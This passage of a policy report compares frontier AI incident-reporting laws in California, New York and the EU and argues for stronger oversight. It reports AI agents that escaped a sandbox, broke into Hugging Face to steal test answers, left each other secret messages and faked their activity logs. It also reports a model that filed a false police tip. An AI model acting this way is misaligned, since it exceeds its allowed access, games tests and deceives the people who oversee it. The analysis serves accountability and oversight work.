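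The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that sign the Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the act's requirements.

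| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Public | Framework and model reports | The same, plus a list of filers | Summaries where needed to limit risk, under the code |
| Government only | Incidents and summaries on internal use | The same, plus details in the disclosure statement | Full framework, model reports and incidents |
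| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

New York's original bill allowed much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reported. The new office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

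Federal law has not overridden the state laws. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, but such an order can't repeal a state statute. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### The Hugging Face attack

The state decided that SB 53 didn't cover the most serious public incident since the law took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its public products and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

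About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases in which their agents gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Reuters linked OpenAI to one more, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of them.

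Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders can't easily find out because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. Starting in 2027, the emergency office has to publish an anonymized annual summary, which should at least show whether the state has received dozens of reports or none.

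The public documents are easier to check, and one has already led to a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated high-risk for cybersecurity. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards the company had not applied. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in this case. The blog is a weak source, but the dispute shows that publishing a framework lets outsiders compare what a company wrote with what it did.

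California has sued OpenAI, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.

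OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When Bonta subpoenaed the details, the company allegedly sent blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

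No court has ruled on the allegations, and there seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 itself. But if the figure of 80 is right, the state's reporting system missed most of what a safety regulator would want to know.

### Counting operations and judging danger

Computing thresholds avoid many of agencies' arguments about what counts as AI. A developer can estimate the operations used to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so California's law covers it. With half as much text, it would take 6 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's.

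Two engineers calculating the computing used to train a model would get nearly the same answer, whereas two Justice Department offices classified the same prisoner risk tool differently. Some gray areas remain, such as whether to count the computing used to generate training data with another model. A threshold can also become outdated as companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing. California's technology department can advise the legislature on changing who is covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

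The definition of a critical safety incident determines what must be reported, and it leaves much more room for judgment than the threshold that determines who must report. California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

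The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face attack.

- **Deception:** It was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit it:** This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.
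- **Increased catastrophic risk:** This was the hardest to show, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Clearer evidence of deception came in late August, when the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state had announced more than two weeks earlier that the attack didn't meet the threshold. In September its emergency office was still defending the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

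Requiring several uncertain conditions at once excludes many cases. Suppose a company's lawyers think each of the three conditions has a 60 percent chance of being met, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The lawyers could honestly advise against filing, even though each condition is more likely than not to be met.

Developers would face a harder judgment than US agencies do in classifying "high-impact" AI. An agency knows what its system does, but a developer has to decide whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe before anyone has investigated it properly, even though reports are collected mainly so that incidents can be investigated. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose a failure of safety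 measures.

An even simpler trigger for reporting would be a model entering someone else's computer system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and several of the later cases, and wouldn't require anyone to predict a catastrophe. It would also cover trivial cases, but a four-line report takes little time to write. The EU's code partly does this by giving developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks. It is less clear how that duty applies to a model that a company hasn't yet released.

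### Models that stay inside the company

Unreleased models are the closest equivalent to the systems agencies leave off their inventories. A company usually has its most capable models for some time before the public does, and may run them with fewer safeguards. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report before it releases a new model, so it can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

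The quarterly summaries are supposed to fill this gap, but the statute requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that carries out no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules give companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for assessments. The US inventories have a similar weakness, since an agency that decides a use isn't high-impact skips the nine risk questions.

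A company can also file on time but give the wrong impression. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded in November that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could leave companies and governments less time to prepare for its dangers.

METR could judge this because Anthropic had given it internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, though it said it based this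 on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

The understatement may have been an honest difference over how to measure something that was changing quickly. But an official who had only the August report could not have noticed it. Like a US agency's assurance that its monitoring is "sufficient," the report gave an answer, but it took someone with access to the underlying evidence to discover that the answer was misleading.

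### Who sees the redacted parts?

Frontier developers can withhold trade secrets, much as police forces withhold investigative methods. New York lets developers redact sensitive details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Readers get less from the FBI's vague inventory entries.

Some companies will fight for more secrecy. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is somewhat persuasive for training data, since a competitor could copy a good dataset. It is much weaker for an incident report, which needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies,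 a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to the statute on CounselStack.

The METR assessment is a harder case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This safety argument could well be right, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be useful to a less careful company. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers have to take METR's word for how strong the evidence is.

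Still, the redactions did less damage than they would have in a report by the company alone. Like the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, METR was independent and had seen evidence that the public couldn't. It published its own conclusion and disclosed that much of the support for it was missing from the public version.

Bonta's complaint describes a more serious kind of secrecy, because OpenAI allegedly withheld the details from the state itself. A regulator that receives a redacted filing is little better placed than the public. Reporting laws therefore need to give the regulator the complete version by default and allow redactions only in what the regulator publishes.

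### What the company hasn't noticed

Agencies sometimes leave AI out of their inventories because they don't know they have bought it. A developer knows which models it has trained, but it may not know what those models have done.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," Fortune reported.

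A tighter deadline wouldn't have helped much, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that takes 60 days to notice an incident can file on day 75 and still meet the deadline. Cutting the limit to 72 hours would bring that report forward only to day 63, whereas checking logs every week would bring it forward much more. The false tip probably wasn't reportable under SB 53 in any case, because it injured nobody and there is no sign that the model was trying to deceive Anthropic.

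OpenAI had the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Mission Local reported that the company had also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Both accounts could be true if staff saw warning signs but didn't understand them. A law that requires companies to report what they discover gives them little reason to look harder and may even discourage them from doing so. Regulators could address this by asking companies how they monitor their models and how long they took to detect each incident.

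### How companies differ from agencies

A regulator of frontier developers has several advantages over someone trying to complete a government inventory. There are probably a dozen or so large developers at most, compared with 342 Dutch municipalities, and everyone in the industry knows who they are. New York will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is missing.

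However, that only shows whether each company has filed. A company can be on New York's list and still report only two of its 20 incidents. The number of incidents that should have been reported is as hard to find out as the number of unlisted government algorithms.

Developers also have the money to comply. A Dutch health service with no spare IT staff can plausibly say it hasn't had time to describe its algorithms, but a company with revenue of $500 million can hire people to write a quarterly summary. A company also pays a fine from its own funds, whereas a fined agency would pay with public money.

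The fines are small, though. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and the leading developers earn far more. The EU's maximum is more serious because it is 3 percent of turnover, so it grows with the company. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation in the OpenAI case, and the total would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, but much higher if every customer the company allegedly misled did.

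A fine also has to outweigh a developer's reasons to stay quiet, which are stronger than an agency's. An agency that reports an embarrassing algorithm risks bad press, but it won't lose its citizens to another agency. A developer that reports an incident could lose customers, alarm investors and give lawyers evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that under mostly voluntary reporting, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI can fairly say that this happened to it, although the state's main complaint is about its conduct and its answers to subpoenas, not its decision to disclose.

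New York City's law on hiring algorithms had the same flaw, since the city checked only employers that had published an audit. Mandatory reporting makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because competitors have to answer the same questions.

OpenAI opposed SB 53's more demanding predecessor, but in August 2026 it asked California to tighten SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI, which has already had to disclose its worst incident and would prefer that its competitors disclose theirs.

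### Statements that there is nothing to report

The required zero return is the easiest remedy to transfer. Every quarter, a named executive at each large developer would have to report the company's incidents or sign a statement that it had found none. California could then answer Bauer-Kahan's question by checking which companies had replied. Because SB 53 already prohibits some false statements about risk, legislators could extend that ban to these returns.

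In California's own first survey of high-risk government algorithms, all 198 agencies that replied reported none, which is a warning against relying on such statements alone. The wording would matter a lot, because "We had no critical safety incidents" leaves all the legal judgments to the company, while "No model gained access to an outside system without permission" is a factual claim that a later discovery could prove wrong. The company should also report in the return whether it assessed the risks of internal use that quarter, so that a skipped assessment would be visible.

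### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access have the best record so far, and California has considered requiring them several times. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits, and an earlier version of SB 53 had a similar requirement. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version, legislators wanted to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require outside evaluations, but companies must describe any they have.

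Companies have voluntarily started giving outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

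These arrangements go well beyond what most agencies allow, but the company still decides their scope. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Readers can therefore learn much more from their report about what the agents did than about whether the company should have prevented it.

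A law could fix this by setting the minimum scope itself and barring companies from ending access because they dislike a report. It should also address who pays the evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticize it, even if it takes no money from the company. That pressure would be weaker if companies paid into a public fund and the regulator assigned evaluators. New York already plans to charge developers for its oversight office, so this approach is plausible.

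There may not be enough qualified evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to build up its supply. The contributors' careers illustrate how small the field is. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency office. A fourth works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's new evaluators. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to find a reviewer with no ties to the company under review.

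### Random checks and reports from victims

An evaluator can check a company's incident reporting without reading every test. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests in a quarter and loses control of its agents in 80 of them. An evaluator who examines 30 tests chosen at random has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.92^30) of finding at least one incident, and can then check whether the company reported it.

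Random checks are much less likely to catch rare events. If only eight of the 1,000 tests involved incidents, the same sample would include at least one of them only about 21 percent of the time. The most dangerous incidents are likely to be rare, so regulators would need to combine random checks with targeted ones, for example of tests in which agents unexpectedly connected to the internet.

Victims are another source of information. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI realized what had happened. California's reporting portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, which gives the state a second list to compare with developers' reports. Most inventories lack one. If outside organizations reported ten intrusions by a company's agents and the company had reported only four of them, it would clearly be underreporting. The comparison would miss any intrusions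 that victims hadn't noticed or couldn't trace to a particular company.

### A regulator that can read the filings

California sends its incident reports to an office that mainly handles disasters and emergencies. That makes sense for an attack in progress, but judging a risk assessment takes different skills. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

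New York's design looks better on paper. The office has its own funding and can write rules on what reports must contain, so it doesn't have to wait for legislators to fix a bad form. It is also part of the financial regulator, which should help because bank supervisors are used to reading confidential filings and asking follow-up questions. But the office can't show results until after the law takes effect in January 2027.

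Reports also have to reach people who can use them. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting how officials share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. If Illinois received the first sign of a dangerous new ability, withholding it from federal security officials would make little sense. But sharing increases the risk of leaks, and companies will write less candidly if they expect their filings to circulate widely.

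### Does reporting make anyone safer?

Critics of these laws object that reports cost money and take staff time without making any model safer. The inventories partly support this objection. Agencies have produced thousands of entries, many of which contain nothing useful about risk, and few citizens seem likely to read them. A frontier developer could similarly publish a long framework every year without changing its practices, and writing it might take engineers away from safety work such as fixing the sandbox.

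SB 53 also did nothing to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible because SB 1047 imposed broader duties, but Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. Even mandatory annual audits might have missed a flaw in a test environment that the company had overlooked.

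The critics are right that a report has no effect by itself, but it can help if someone learns from it in time. If OpenAI had needed to report the irregularities it noticed in May, a competent regulator could have asked whether the agents were still contained, weeks before the attack in July. Other developers could also have checked their own sandboxes. No one can know whether they would have, but a warning would have been relevant to Anthropic and Meta, which turned out to have similar problems.

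There is also some evidence that written commitments affect what companies do. According to Fortune (2026), about a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. It said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. SB 53 requires developers to publish thresholds like this one, which makes them harder to ignore quietly, though OpenAI might have acted the same way without any law, particularly after such a public failure.

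Legislators can make reporting less work without losing the information. Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident, so that engineers aren't doing paperwork during an emergency. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, which would also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. They also suggest letting companies report some incidents anonymously and in aggregate. That would encourage candor but make it harder for the regulator to follow up, so it suits minor incidents better than serious ones.

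Cost is a weaker argument against frontier AI reporting rules than against inventories, because few companies would have to file. If a dozen companies each employed five people full time on reporting, that would be 60 jobs across some of the richest companies in the world. These numbers are a guess, and the real burden could be larger if states adopt different forms and deadlines. Developers probably have more to lose from what the reports reveal than from the expense of preparing them, but governments want the reports for that same information.
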